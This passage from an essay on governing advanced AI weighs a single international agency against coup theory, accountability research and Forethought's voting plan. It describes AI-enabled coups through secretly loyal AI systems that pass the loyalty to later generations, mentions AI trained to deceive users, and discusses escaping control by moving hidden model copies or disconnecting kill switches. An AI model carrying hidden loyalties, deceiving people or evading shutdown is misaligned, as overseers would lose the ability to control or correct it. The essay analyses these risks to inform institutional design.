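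In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the flaws were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Sam Altman, however, said on a podcast the next day that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

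Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure of security flaws, because banks and governments need time to repair their systems before a flaw becomes public. She opposes slowing discovery, because people trust a cryptographic system only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. The NSA's reported rules would both control disclosure and slow discovery. Goldwasser also doubts that mathematics will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the field, but most cryptographers without a company would probably agree with her.

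The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." A Reuters source said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates also hold for codebreaking, which nobody outside the laboratories can check, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. It might still be worthwhile if organisations use the time to replace vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own replacement forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, but most organisations will be slower.

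The NSA wanted similar power in the late 1970s, when its director, Bobby Inman, said he wanted the same authority over cryptography that the government had over atomic energy. That would have made new codes "born secret", meaning classified from the moment they were created. Academics resisted, and he had to settle for a voluntary scheme in which they could show the NSA their papers before publication. Some foreign cryptographers fear that, under the rules Reuters described, the government could classify their own work and forbid them to see it.

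The agency also has a conflict of interest much like the AEC's. It is supposed to protect American communications and to break into other people's, so it has reason both to fix a newly discovered weakness and to exploit it. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) gives two precedents. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which the government would hold spare keys, and the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced an official standard for generating cryptographic keys. In both cases the remedy came from outsiders who were free to examine the government's work, and the proposed rules would reduce the number of such outsiders.

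VandeHei describes the NSA's role as "like a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He calls the approach smart and proactive. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause and said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

If the reports are right, this episode favours the critics more than the earlier ones do, even though the danger is real and the officials may have chosen well. The government used private requests to gain a say over what researchers outside government could investigate. Nobody had voted on this, and the public learned of it from unnamed sources weeks or months later. But reporters found out, companies and cryptographers objected in public, and Congress can still demand an explanation. People could not count on any of these checks under an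 agency that had no rivals and no government above it.

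## Could anyone stop an agency that alone held the technology?

The critic who asked in 2016 what would counterbalance the agency was raising an old problem about armies. A government needs soldiers to protect it, but soldiers who can defeat its enemies can often defeat the government too. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Between 1945 and 2002, coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships, according to figures cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015).

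### A guard strong enough to take over

Consider a simplified calculation with invented numbers. Suppose the agency's leaders care only about their own gain, and obey if their reward for obedience is at least *p* × *V*, where *p* is the chance that an attempt to seize power succeeds and *V* is what they would gain if it did. Let *V* be 100. If the chance of success is one in ten, a reward of 10 is enough to keep them loyal. If sole access to advanced technology raises the chance to nine in ten, the reward has to be 90, so the world would have to give the leaders nearly as much as they could take by force.

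Real officials have consciences, and most generals who could stage a coup never try. McMahon and Slantchev raise a different objection to this reasoning, that a general who overthrows the government inherits its enemies. When soldiers in Mali overthrew the president in March 2012, they still faced a Tuareg rebellion.

In their model, the general loses something by attempting a coup, even if it succeeds, and he benefits from either loyalty or treason only if he survives any outside threat. Suppose he loses 20 by trying. With no outside enemy, a reward of 70 is then enough to keep him loyal. If an enemy would defeat whoever was in charge half the time, 50 is enough, and if the enemy would win three times in four, 10 is enough. The required reward is now *pV* − *C*/*q*, where *C* is the loss from the attempt and *q* is the chance of surviving the enemy. It falls as the enemy becomes more dangerous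 because loyalty and treason are both worth less, while the loss from the attempt stays the same.

In the model, no coups happen when the ruler and the general both know how serious the threat is. The ruler funds the army only up to the point where the general would be tempted to seize power, even if that leaves the army too weak for its job. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi, who had himself taken power in a coup, deliberately kept his army weak. But if the threat is grave enough, the ruler can safely spend whatever the army needs.

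Coups happen in the model when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the threat gives a powerful army to a general who has little to fear from outside, while one who underestimates it keeps the army loyal but unprepared. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about the threat, rather than the threat itself, raises the risk of disloyalty. They also cite two studies that found fewer coups during wars and international crises. This fits their model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that soldiers busy fighting have fewer chances to plot.

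The model is much less comforting about a controlling agency than about an ordinary army. Let *S* be the general's strength compared with the ruler's own bodyguard, so that a coup succeeds with probability *S*/(*S* + 1). Let *b* be his benefit from staying loyal and *c* the cost of a coup, both as fractions of the value of ruling. He stays loyal only if the outside threat, measured on the same scale as his strength, is at least

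(*S*/*c*) × [*S*/(*S* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)].

McMahon and Slantchev's charts use *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.30. With those values, a general with a strength of 4 stays loyal if the threat is at least 3.3, and one with a strength of 16 needs a threat of about 21. As his strength increases further, the threat needed to keep him loyal approaches one and a half times his strength. An agency built to defeat every challenger would face a far smaller threat relative to its strength.

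Unsafe AI would be a threat of a kind, and a faction that seized the agency would have to deal with it too. But the faction would also have the agency's tools. If the agency had done its job well, the danger might have faded while the agency remained strong. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that a government that has armed its soldiers against a threat could be in danger if that threat suddenly ended, though their model does not cover this case.

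The world would also depend on the agency's own account of how dangerous AI was. With little other information, governments would have to choose between withholding resources the agency might need and trusting it.

### What citizens can do together

Citizens, as well as soldiers, can remove a ruler. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) argued that officials in some countries respect people's rights because citizens police them, and that the main difficulty for citizens is acting together.

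To explain the difficulty, Weingast's *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005) starts with a society of one sovereign and two citizens. The sovereign stays in power unless both citizens resist, so he robs one and shares the loot with the other. Resisting alone would leave the victim worse off and wouldn't remove him. She therefore does nothing unless she expects the other citizen to help, and the sovereign has bribed that citizen not to.

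The neighbour may help anyway if he expects to be robbed next and trusts her to come to his defence. This works only if they agree on what counts as going too far, which a constitution can define. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe such constitutions as pacts that enforce themselves. Officials find it in their interest to keep to the limits because they expect citizens to join in punishing violations. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* gives three conditions for such a pact. The limits on the ruler must be public and reasonably clear, the ruler and the citizens must both gain from the bargain, and it must serve every politically important group.

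Clear limits on a technology agency would be hard to write. Everyone can see when a president cancels an election, but few people could tell whether the agency had refused a licence because the project was dangerous or because the applicant had criticised it. Companies that already had licences might also keep quiet when a competitor lost one, since they would gain from having less competition.

Member countries would face a related problem. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, ask what stops a central government from overwhelming its member states, and what stops the members from undermining the union by not doing their share. Weakening the central government to solve the first problem makes the second worse, and strengthening it does the opposite. An agency too weak to overpower the United States or China might also be too weak to shut down a secret laboratory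 in either country.

Sole control of decisive technology would make resistance harder. Coordination helps the two citizens only because together they are stronger than the sovereign. If they would lose even when acting together, a perfectly clear constitution gives them little reason to resist.

People outside the agency could refuse to cooperate with it. An agency needs staff, electricity, food and spare parts, and if it has to get these from other people, those people can withhold them. In a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib, Hadfield and Weingast argue that a government cannot sustain law unless it is kept in check by needing private citizens to help enforce it. If they are right, an agency's dependence on other people may restrain it more than its charter does.

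The founders could also make the agency less worth capturing. Weingast, quoted by Econlib, has written that "all successful constitutions lower the stakes of politics". An office that can only refuse permits is a much smaller prize than a laboratory with the best AI in the world. In the earlier example without a cost for the attempt, cutting the prize from 100 to 20 would cut the necessary reward from 90 to 18, even if a seizure of power were just as likely to succeed.

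### When rulers no longer need people

Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to produce taxable wealth. This dependence gives rulers a reason to keep their promises. A leader who can freely cheat his supporters will have trouble recruiting any, so he may gain by accepting a council that can hold him to his word.

Advanced AI could make these people unnecessary. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider systems that surpass the best human experts at work such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking. They describe three ways in which such systems could help a small group, or even one person, take over a country:

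- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that put his orders first. People sometimes refuse improper orders. In 1973, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could order its systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the generation after that. Eventually the armed forces might buy robots that answered to him. Researchers had already trained AI systems to deceive users by 2025, but the deception was basic and easy to discover.
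- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the best systems for themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion systems at once, if each needed about as much computation as a human brain.

The group would not need to control the whole army. In 1967, sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and in 1981 ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana. Small forces like these can win if no one else intervenes.

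Paine (2022) points out that soldiers can be disloyal to a dictator either by staging a coup or by declining to save him from a popular uprising. An army of robots loyal to one person would do neither. If the controlling agency had such an army, neither the public nor the agency's other staff could hope that the guards would change sides.

Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If several projects have similar abilities, each can examine the others' systems for hidden loyalties, and an army can buy from more than one of them. If one project is far ahead, nobody outside has the skill to check its work, and the AI systems its own inspectors rely on may share any hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project could also ease the race between developers, invest more in safety and better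 protect its systems from theft.

The past coups show that a small force can be enough, but the rest of the case depends on reasoning about systems that did not exist when Davidson and colleagues wrote. A lead in AI may also be hard to keep. According to *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, rivals and eventually freely available models will catch up quickly. The post expresses little optimism about this, because it would also let smaller groups cause serious disruption. A controlling agency would have to stop others from catching up, which would prevent that disruption but also preserve the agency's lead.

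### A company with a few months' lead

A company could end up in the same position without anyone deciding to give it a monopoly. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026), who writes about the pace of AI progress, begins by observing that police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Similarly, people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI-driven hacking, fraud and drones.

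When Cotra wrote this in June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of each other, so a government that distrusted one of them could buy protection from another. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous difference in ability. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimated 40% chance that better software alone will bring as much progress in the four months after AI research becomes fully automatic as three years did before. In that case, Cotra writes, people might have to rely entirely on Claude, Anthropic's AI, to protect themselves from Claude.

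The leading company could then gain power over the state in two ways. It could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces while training it to obey the company, which Cotra compares to having foreign double agents run the government. Or it could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened even the American military. Both possibilities depend on how fast AI improves, because governments and competitors would have more time to respond if the lead took years to widen.

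Keeping several companies level with one another would help, but it would be hard to arrange, and a closer race leaves less time for safety work. Cotra is more interested in two rules. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. An outside body would have to check that companies followed both.

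A controlling agency that licensed companies could be that outside body. But an agency that was the only user of the technology would have to give up its monopoly to follow the rule about selling its models. Nobody outside the agency would be well equipped to check whether those models obeyed the law.

One reader replied to Cotra that governments would more likely fully or partly nationalise the companies, and that the executive branch might then control what their AI systems were trained to do. The problem would then lie with a president instead of a chief executive. Another reader asked whether people could avoid these trade-offs by stopping before AI matched human researchers at AI research, which is the argument for a ban.

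### Why decent people might not be enough

The danger discussed so far comes from somebody who wants to seize power, but the agency's founders might have no such plans. People who worry about a single AI project have compared it to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which wise characters refuse to take because they fear what it would do to them. Tolkien's Ring corrupts people by magic, but a more ordinary explanation of how power corrupts people is that it insulates them from social pressure.

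Most people behave reasonably well, partly because they live among others with roughly as much power as they have. Their colleagues, neighbours and customers can object, refuse to help, or leave. Someone who needs nobody can ignore all of them. An organisation could end up in the same position, and a very powerful one would also attract ambitious people who wanted to run it.

This conjecture is plausible but unproven. It fits the record of the Atomic Energy Commission, which did some of its worst things where outsiders could not see and object. Staff at an agency set up to prevent a catastrophe could also justify almost anything as the safer course if they believed they were saving humanity. Even if they never abused their position, everyone else would live under their domination.

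An international consortium would be easier to pressure than a company, since its member governments could complain, withhold money or recall their staff. These pressures would weaken as the consortium grew less dependent on its members.

### Who could still resist

Defenders of an agency can reply that its staff would be too numerous and divided to seize power, since they would come from rival countries and many would refuse to join a plot or report it. McMahon and Slantchev mention that large, complicated armies may be harder to turn against a government, which might explain why the Soviet, North Korean and Chinese armies stayed out of politics. They think such cases are exceptional. Christiano's point about a parallel industry also applies here. If an illegal chip factory needs hundreds of people, a legal one does too, and those people can stop work.

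This reply works well for an agency that licenses others, because such an agency can do little without inspectors, lawyers and clerks. For an agency that is the technology's only user, the reply holds only as long as people do the work. That agency would be better placed than any other organisation to replace its staff with AI. Division is also not enough if those who disapprove merely stand aside, as the small coups in Dahomey and Ghana suggest.

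Another reply is that the agency's factories and data centres would be large, immobile, easy to find, and dependent on surrounding countries for electricity and supplies. If the agency were founded in 2040, states would also keep the weapons they already had, including nuclear missiles. These might deter it, much as the Red Army limited what the United States could do with its atomic monopoly.

This is the best available defence of an agency with sole use of the technology, at least in its early years. It also applies to a company with a decisive lead, because a government can cut off the power to a data centre on its own territory. However, the defence would fail if the agency invented a way to stop missiles or secretly moved copies of its AI elsewhere. Governments would also have to agree that the agency had gone too far, which is Weingast's coordination problem again, and if it seized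 power gradually, there might never be an obvious moment to act. If they did attack, they might destroy the only organisation able to stop someone else from building unsafe AI.

A ban that also bound the agency would leave it without secret AI. Both *p* and *V* in the earlier calculation would then be lower, so keeping the agency obedient would cost less. The equipment inspectors needed to count chips and measure electricity use would be of little help in a coup. McMahon and Slantchev suggest the same may be true of submarines and fighter jets. People would still have to worry about the armies of the countries behind the ban, but that problem already exists.

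The ban avoids creating an overwhelmingly strong guard only if everyone obeys it. Davidson and colleagues argue that safeguards on dangerous capabilities nobody is supposed to use must be impossible to get around, or one person could end up with sole access. Similarly, a government or company that secretly broke the ban could have no competitors, because the others had kept their word. To prevent this, someone would have to discover the project before it succeeded, and the countries behind the ban would have to be willing to shut it down even if it belonged to one of them.

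## What would hold the agency to account?

An agency that shut down a member government's secret project would be holding that government to account. Somebody would also have to hold the agency to account, and be able to dismantle it if necessary. The critic asked about this in 2016.

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as some people's right to hold others to standards, judge whether they have met them, and punish them if they have not. Both sides have to accept the standards and each other's authority, so force alone doesn't count. A country that bombed the agency's data centres would restrain it without holding it to account.

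Accountability in this sense comes after officials act, whereas checks and balances stop them from acting until somebody with different interests agrees. An American president's veto is a check, while impeachment is a form of accountability. Fear of punishment may deter people in advance, but the agency would need checks as well if its first serious mistake could be irreversible.

### Seven mechanisms

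Grant and Keohane found seven kinds of accountability in world politics. Fewer of them would remain if only the agency used the technology than if it licensed others to use it.

| Mechanism | How it works now | If the agency licenses others | If the agency alone uses the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors demote or dismiss subordinates | Works, except at the top | Works, except at the top, and matters less as machines replace staff |
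| Supervisory | States control an organisation through its board | Works | Works while the leaders still obey the board |
| Fiscal | Funders hold back money, as some countries have done with UN dues | Works | Fails once the agency earns its own income |
| Legal | Courts restrict or punish officials | Works if governments enforce the rulings | Works only if the agency chooses to obey |
| Market | Investors and customers go elsewhere | Mostly fails, since nobody else issues licences | Fails |
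| Peer | Similar organisations judge one another's work | Partly works, since companies and universities have the expertise | Fails for lack of peers |
| Reputational | Public disapproval costs prestige and support | Works weakly | Works weakly, and secrecy weakens it further |

Grant and Keohane consider bodies such as the World Bank, which critics often call unaccountable, more accountable than companies, campaign groups or powerful states. These bodies rely on governments for money and authority, and governments use this as leverage. Joseph Stiglitz, the World Bank's chief economist, had to resign after he antagonised the American government.

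A new agency would probably start out just as dependent. If it alone had the decisive technology, it could become like a great power, which doesn't depend on others for money and has little to fear except disapproval. In early 2003 France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to an American attack on Iraq, but the United States attacked anyway.

Control over money helped the English parliament gain power over the king in the seventeenth century, but it might give governments less power over the agency. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project in which countries buy shares and receive part of the profits. This gives them a reason to join, but after a few profitable years the project would be paying the governments that oversee it, instead of relying on them for money. A government that depended on the dividend might not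 look hard for abuses.

Peer accountability is the most serious loss, because without it nobody can check what the agency says. In 1995 Greenpeace alleged that the Brent Spar, an oil installation Shell wanted to sink at sea, contained 5,000 tons of oil. Greenpeace later admitted that this was far too high, and an independent marine certification body broadly confirmed Shell's much lower estimate. The estimates could be checked because other people knew how to measure oil in a tank, but nobody outside the agency would have models comparable to its own.

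One remedy is to have several laboratories inside the monopoly. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio proposed a multilateral network of research laboratories to work on safe and defensive AI. Laboratories in different countries could repeat one another's tests, as long as they did not all answer to the same director.

### Who has the right to judge?

The World Bank answers to the governments that created and fund it, an arrangement Grant and Keohane call delegation. It has also talked of giving poor people more power over the institutions that affect them, which they call participation. They point out that the Bank can't easily answer to both poor people and the US Treasury secretary. The "democratic oversight" that *Taking control* promises for MAGIC could also mean either oversight by a few elected governments or oversight by everyone whose life the AI might change.

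Strong overseers would not be enough to give the agency a right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish this right from the widespread belief that an institution has it. Their standards, published in 2006, ask for more than the formal consent of states but less than a world democracy:

- **Continuing consent.** Democratic states go on agreeing to the institution after they have founded it.
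- **Minimal morality.** It doesn't persistently violate the least controversial human rights.
- **Comparative benefit.** It does more good than the feasible alternatives.
- **Integrity.** Its conduct roughly matches its declared aims and procedures.
- **Openness.** Outsiders can get the information they need to judge all this, and can challenge the institution's goals as well as its performance.

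A controlling agency could meet the standards on human rights and integrity if its staff behaved well. The consent standard is harder to meet, because consent means little when refusing would be ruinous. Under Forethought's plan, for example, countries that kept training forbidden models would lose all AI-related trade. Comparative benefit is even harder to establish. The agency is justified only if the world would be worse off without it, and once it had a monopoly, nobody could observe what would have happened otherwise.

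Robert Dahl, one of the best-known theorists of democracy, doubted in 1999 that international organisations could be democratic. Citizens have less influence as a political unit grows, and they have to delegate more. In a world assembly of 1,000 members, each would represent about eight million people. Even in established democracies, voters have little control over foreign policy, which most of them know little about. A larger population also has more varied interests, so it is harder to say what would be good for everyone. Dahl thought it more honest to call these organisations bargaining systems run by officials. He thought the loss of democracy should count against them, but he did not conclude that countries should abolish them.

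Grant and Keohane accept much of this. They see no global public that could vote as one, and cite surveys from the 1990s in which only 15% of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world. But they argue that courts, budgets and supervising governments can all restrain an organisation that has no voters. They also quote the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who complained that critics compare the European Union with an ideal democracy instead of with real ones, which also leave many decisions to unelected bodies.

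This is a good defence of the World Bank. It is a weaker defence of an agency that could become more powerful than its supervisors, and it offers little to people who can't control their own governments. Grant and Keohane themselves warn that democracies tend to favour their own citizens over foreigners.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) favors a coalition of democracies over giving everyone a vote. It argues that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a world government in practice, because its board would decide what the AI obeyed. Giving everyone a vote might then bring a dictator to power. In a survey of 24 countries that Forethought cites, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. Forethought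 would also fix each country's votes in advance, so that a government couldn't gain votes by using artificial wombs or digital citizens to multiply its electorate.

Forethought adds that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it only about tenfold. That is a fair reason to worry more about autocracy than about a narrow coalition, but the billions of people left out would still have to live with the coalition's decisions.

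### What kinds of world government would people accept?

Many writers assume that the public would never accept a world government. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) tested this assumption on more than 42,000 people between 2017 and 2021, in 17 countries that together have 54% of the world's population: Argentina, Australia, Canada, China, Colombia, Egypt, France, Hungary, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia, South Korea, Spain, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

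Ghassim and Pauli randomly assigned respondents to groups and described a different world government to each. One group heard no details. Others heard that the government would be democratic, with elections or other ways for citizens to take part, or that it would deal only with global issues and leave the rest to national governments. People answered on a six-point scale with no neutral option.

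| Description of the world government | Support, counting countries equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Limited to global issues such as COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues such as COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

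People were randomly assigned to hear different descriptions, so the descriptions must explain the differences between groups. People apparently dislike the phrase "world government" more than what it might describe. Support for a democratic government limited to global issues ranged from 75% to 82% in the seven most supportive countries, which included Egypt, India and Hungary, and was 56% even in Russia.

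The exception was the United States, where majorities rejected every version. Opposition there fell from 70% when people heard no details to 55% for a democratic government limited to global issues. Almost a third of the American sample also skipped the question, which hardly anyone did in most other countries. This is the most awkward result for defenders of an AI agency, because the agency would need American consent more than any other country's.

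The favourable numbers probably overstate support for the idea. Ghassim and Pauli gave climate change, poverty, peace and the pandemic as examples of global issues, and they mentioned no drawbacks. Respondents did not have to imagine an agency refusing their employer a computer or sending inspectors to their town. Still, the survey suggests that a narrow mandate and a vote each make a world authority more acceptable. The public also judges existing institutions less harshly than scholars do. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* found that most people do not see global governance as highly undemocratic. This is evidence of the belief in legitimacy that Buchanan and Keohane describe, but it does not show that these institutions have the right to rule.

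### A plan with numbers in it

Most proposals for an international AI project leave the voting rules for later. Forethought's plan specifies them, which makes it unusually easy to examine, though Forethought warned that many of the details were probably wrong.

The plan's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would pay one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Nobody else could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model without permission, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

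Voting power would be proportional to shares in the project. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries that obeyed the rules 10%. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, what values to give it and how to punish violations, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

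The second condition matters because the United States might otherwise be able to reach two-thirds by itself. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and those votes dropped out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. Only the founders' separate agreement would then restrain it. The plan's summary includes that requirement, but the draft treaty's voting clause does not.

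### Bringing it to an end

A mandate with an expiry date is the most direct answer to the critic of 2016, because the agency would close unless its supporters won a vote to keep it open.

Forethought took the idea from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under temporary agreements. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the Americans began with 60.1% of the votes, and that the rules kept them above 50.5% however many countries joined. In return, they promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and took management away from COMSAT, an American company, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

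So a dominant founder can give up control of an important technology on schedule. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and the Americans cared most about the early decisions. A country whose lead in AI was growing would have less reason to keep such a promise, as Forethought acknowledges. COMSAT's managers also could not use satellites to resist the change.

The draft treaty for AGI would replace its temporary arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. Five years is a long time if the project's power grows as fast as Forethought fears. The draft does not specify what happens if members miss the deadline. If the temporary arrangements continued, whoever benefited from them would have a strong reason to stall, but if everything lapsed, the ban on private projects would end immediately.

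The founders could avoid both outcomes by separating the laboratory from the ban. Without a new agreement, the laboratory would have to stop training and lock up its models, but national laws against forbidden projects would stay in force and inspections would continue. Closing the laboratory would be a fairly safe default. It would still leave behind skilled staff and perhaps hidden copies of the models, so the inspectors might first have to investigate their former colleagues at the laboratory.

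A right to withdraw would let each member protest on its own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a country to leave on three months' notice, and North Korea's departure shows the danger of allowing this. A threat to leave is most effective when the country could build the forbidden technology by itself, which is when its departure would endanger everyone else. A small country without chip factories would gain almost no influence from this right.

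Members might instead be free to leave the project but not the ban. A dissatisfied country could take back its money and scientists and stop hosting data centres, but inspectors would still visit. This is a weaker threat than full withdrawal, though it would hurt an agency that needed that support. To keep the ban from becoming permanent, the treaty could let a large enough group of countries end it together. Forethought's draft has neither a withdrawal clause nor a court.

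### Dividing the work

In Forethought's plan, the same board would decide which company got the contract, when to release a model, which countries were obeying the rules and what to do about those that weren't. It could accuse a rival of breaking the rules, rule against it and benefit from the penalty. Separate bodies could instead issue licences, inspect and enforce the rules, so that inspectors would have no stake in who got a licence.

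*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends something similar for a project under the American government. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to block new models or refuse to let existing ones do more. Auditors would examine the managers' precautions, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people responsible for reducing a risk would not also measure it.

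A government that appoints the licensing chief, the inspectors and the judges can control all three, even if their offices are separate. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues for separated powers and federalism for AI, but acknowledges that such arrangements rely on the institutions of liberal democracies. Some of a world agency's members would not have those institutions.

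The founding countries could also divide control of the computers and models. Forethought proposes putting half the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and giving every founder's leaders access to kill switches. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt its models' weights, and at least six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock them.

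The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key like this in 1979. Take a curve of the form

y = *a* + *b*x + *c*x² + *d*x³ + *e*x⁴ + *f*x⁵,

and let *a* be the secret key. Give each of the nine countries one point on the curve. There are six unknown numbers, so any six countries can combine their points, work out the curve and recover the key. With the right kind of arithmetic, five countries working together learn nothing about it. The mathematics is reliable, but it protects only a locked model. While the AI is running, its weights sit unlocked in somebody's data centre.

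Outsiders would find it easier to notice abuse if the agency published its limits, its decisions and most of its reasons, and withheld only the technical details that would help someone build a weapon. Grant and Keohane stress that information should not be limited to the power-holder and its sponsors. Otherwise the overseers can become a small group with privileged access to secrets, as Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did.

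Staff will often be the first to know about a problem. Hastings-Woodhouse wants engineers to report to the leadership every quarter, and also whenever the computing power behind a model grows by a set amount or a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones. An engineer who disagreed with the leadership could complain through a protected channel, where the complaint would have to be resolved and not just recorded. Someone else would present the case to keep the engineer anonymous.

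People outside the agency would need a court where they could challenge its decisions. In October 2001 the UN put a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and governments froze his assets. No UN court would hear his case. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation that applied the freeze to him in the European Union, because he had not had a proper chance to answer the evidence. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases, and the UN took Kadi off the list in 2012.

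It took Kadi eleven years to get off the UN's sanctions list, but he could challenge the sanctions in court because the UN relied on European officials to freeze his bank accounts, and those officials had to obey European judges. People could challenge a technology agency in the same way if it relied on national police. But if the agency could switch off a company's chips remotely, it would not need officials who answer to national judges, so its founders would have to set up a separate court where people could challenge it.

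### Three things that could go wrong

Suppose the project's managers and an American president decide to keep the AI for themselves. Under Forethought's plan, the other eight founders could not dismiss the managers, because hiring and firing are not on its list of major decisions and the United States has enough votes to decide anything that isn't on the list. The eight could refuse to unlock new models, shut down the data centres on their own soil and stop selling chip-making equipment to the Americans. But if a powerful enough model was already running in the United States, stopping it would depend on whether the kill switches there still worked, and American engineers could try to disconnect them.

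A shutdown switch is a poor safeguard against the owner of the building, who could keep others from reaching it in time. Chips that stopped working unless six founders renewed their permission every few days would be harder to get around, if engineers could make them tamper-proof. The founders should also be able to dismiss the managers without American votes, though the United States might well refuse to accept this. Neither change would help if the contractor had built a secret loyalty into the AI, because all nine governments would willingly unlock it without knowing about the loyalty.

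Suppose the managers ask for permission to release an untested model and seize a rival country's chips, claiming that the rival is weeks away from an uncontrollable AI when it isn't. Forethought's plan does better in this case because both requests would need the agreement of six founders, but those founders would still be relying on the agency's own account of the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse would set up a division to track adversaries' progress, but it would be part of the same project.

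A fast warning system would be valuable in a real emergency, but it could make a false alarm worse by leaving less time for anyone to object. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Independent inspectors could expose a false alarm, but governments might ignore them, as the United States and its allies did over Iraq.

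The founders could limit the damage by allowing managers to use emergency powers only to stop activities. Managers could halt a training run at once, but the halt would end after 30 days unless a separate body renewed it. Releasing a model or attacking a rival would always require the full vote. A mistaken halt would waste time and money, for which the agency could pay compensation. The risk is that a real runaway AI might spread while the founders debated whether to use the only system able to fight it.

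A council can also fail because its members can't agree on anything. Forethought's voting rule would let any four founders block a major decision, even New Zealand, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, which together have only about 90 million people. The United States could block one on its own, including any attempt to punish the country. That would in effect give it the veto that Baruch refused to allow in 1946.

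Intelsat had a way to break deadlocks. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of them, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it, and the Americans still needed some allies. In practice members made most decisions unanimously, perhaps because everyone knew how a vote would end.

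A similar rule would suit the agency's routine work. Inspectors need salaries even when governments are quarrelling, and a hostile member should not be able to end inspections by blocking the budget. The rule would be dangerous for decisions to release a new model, because a majority that wanted to go ahead would only have to wait 60 days. If members deadlock over a release, the model should stay locked, even if a few small countries are being unreasonable.

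## What freedoms would people lose?

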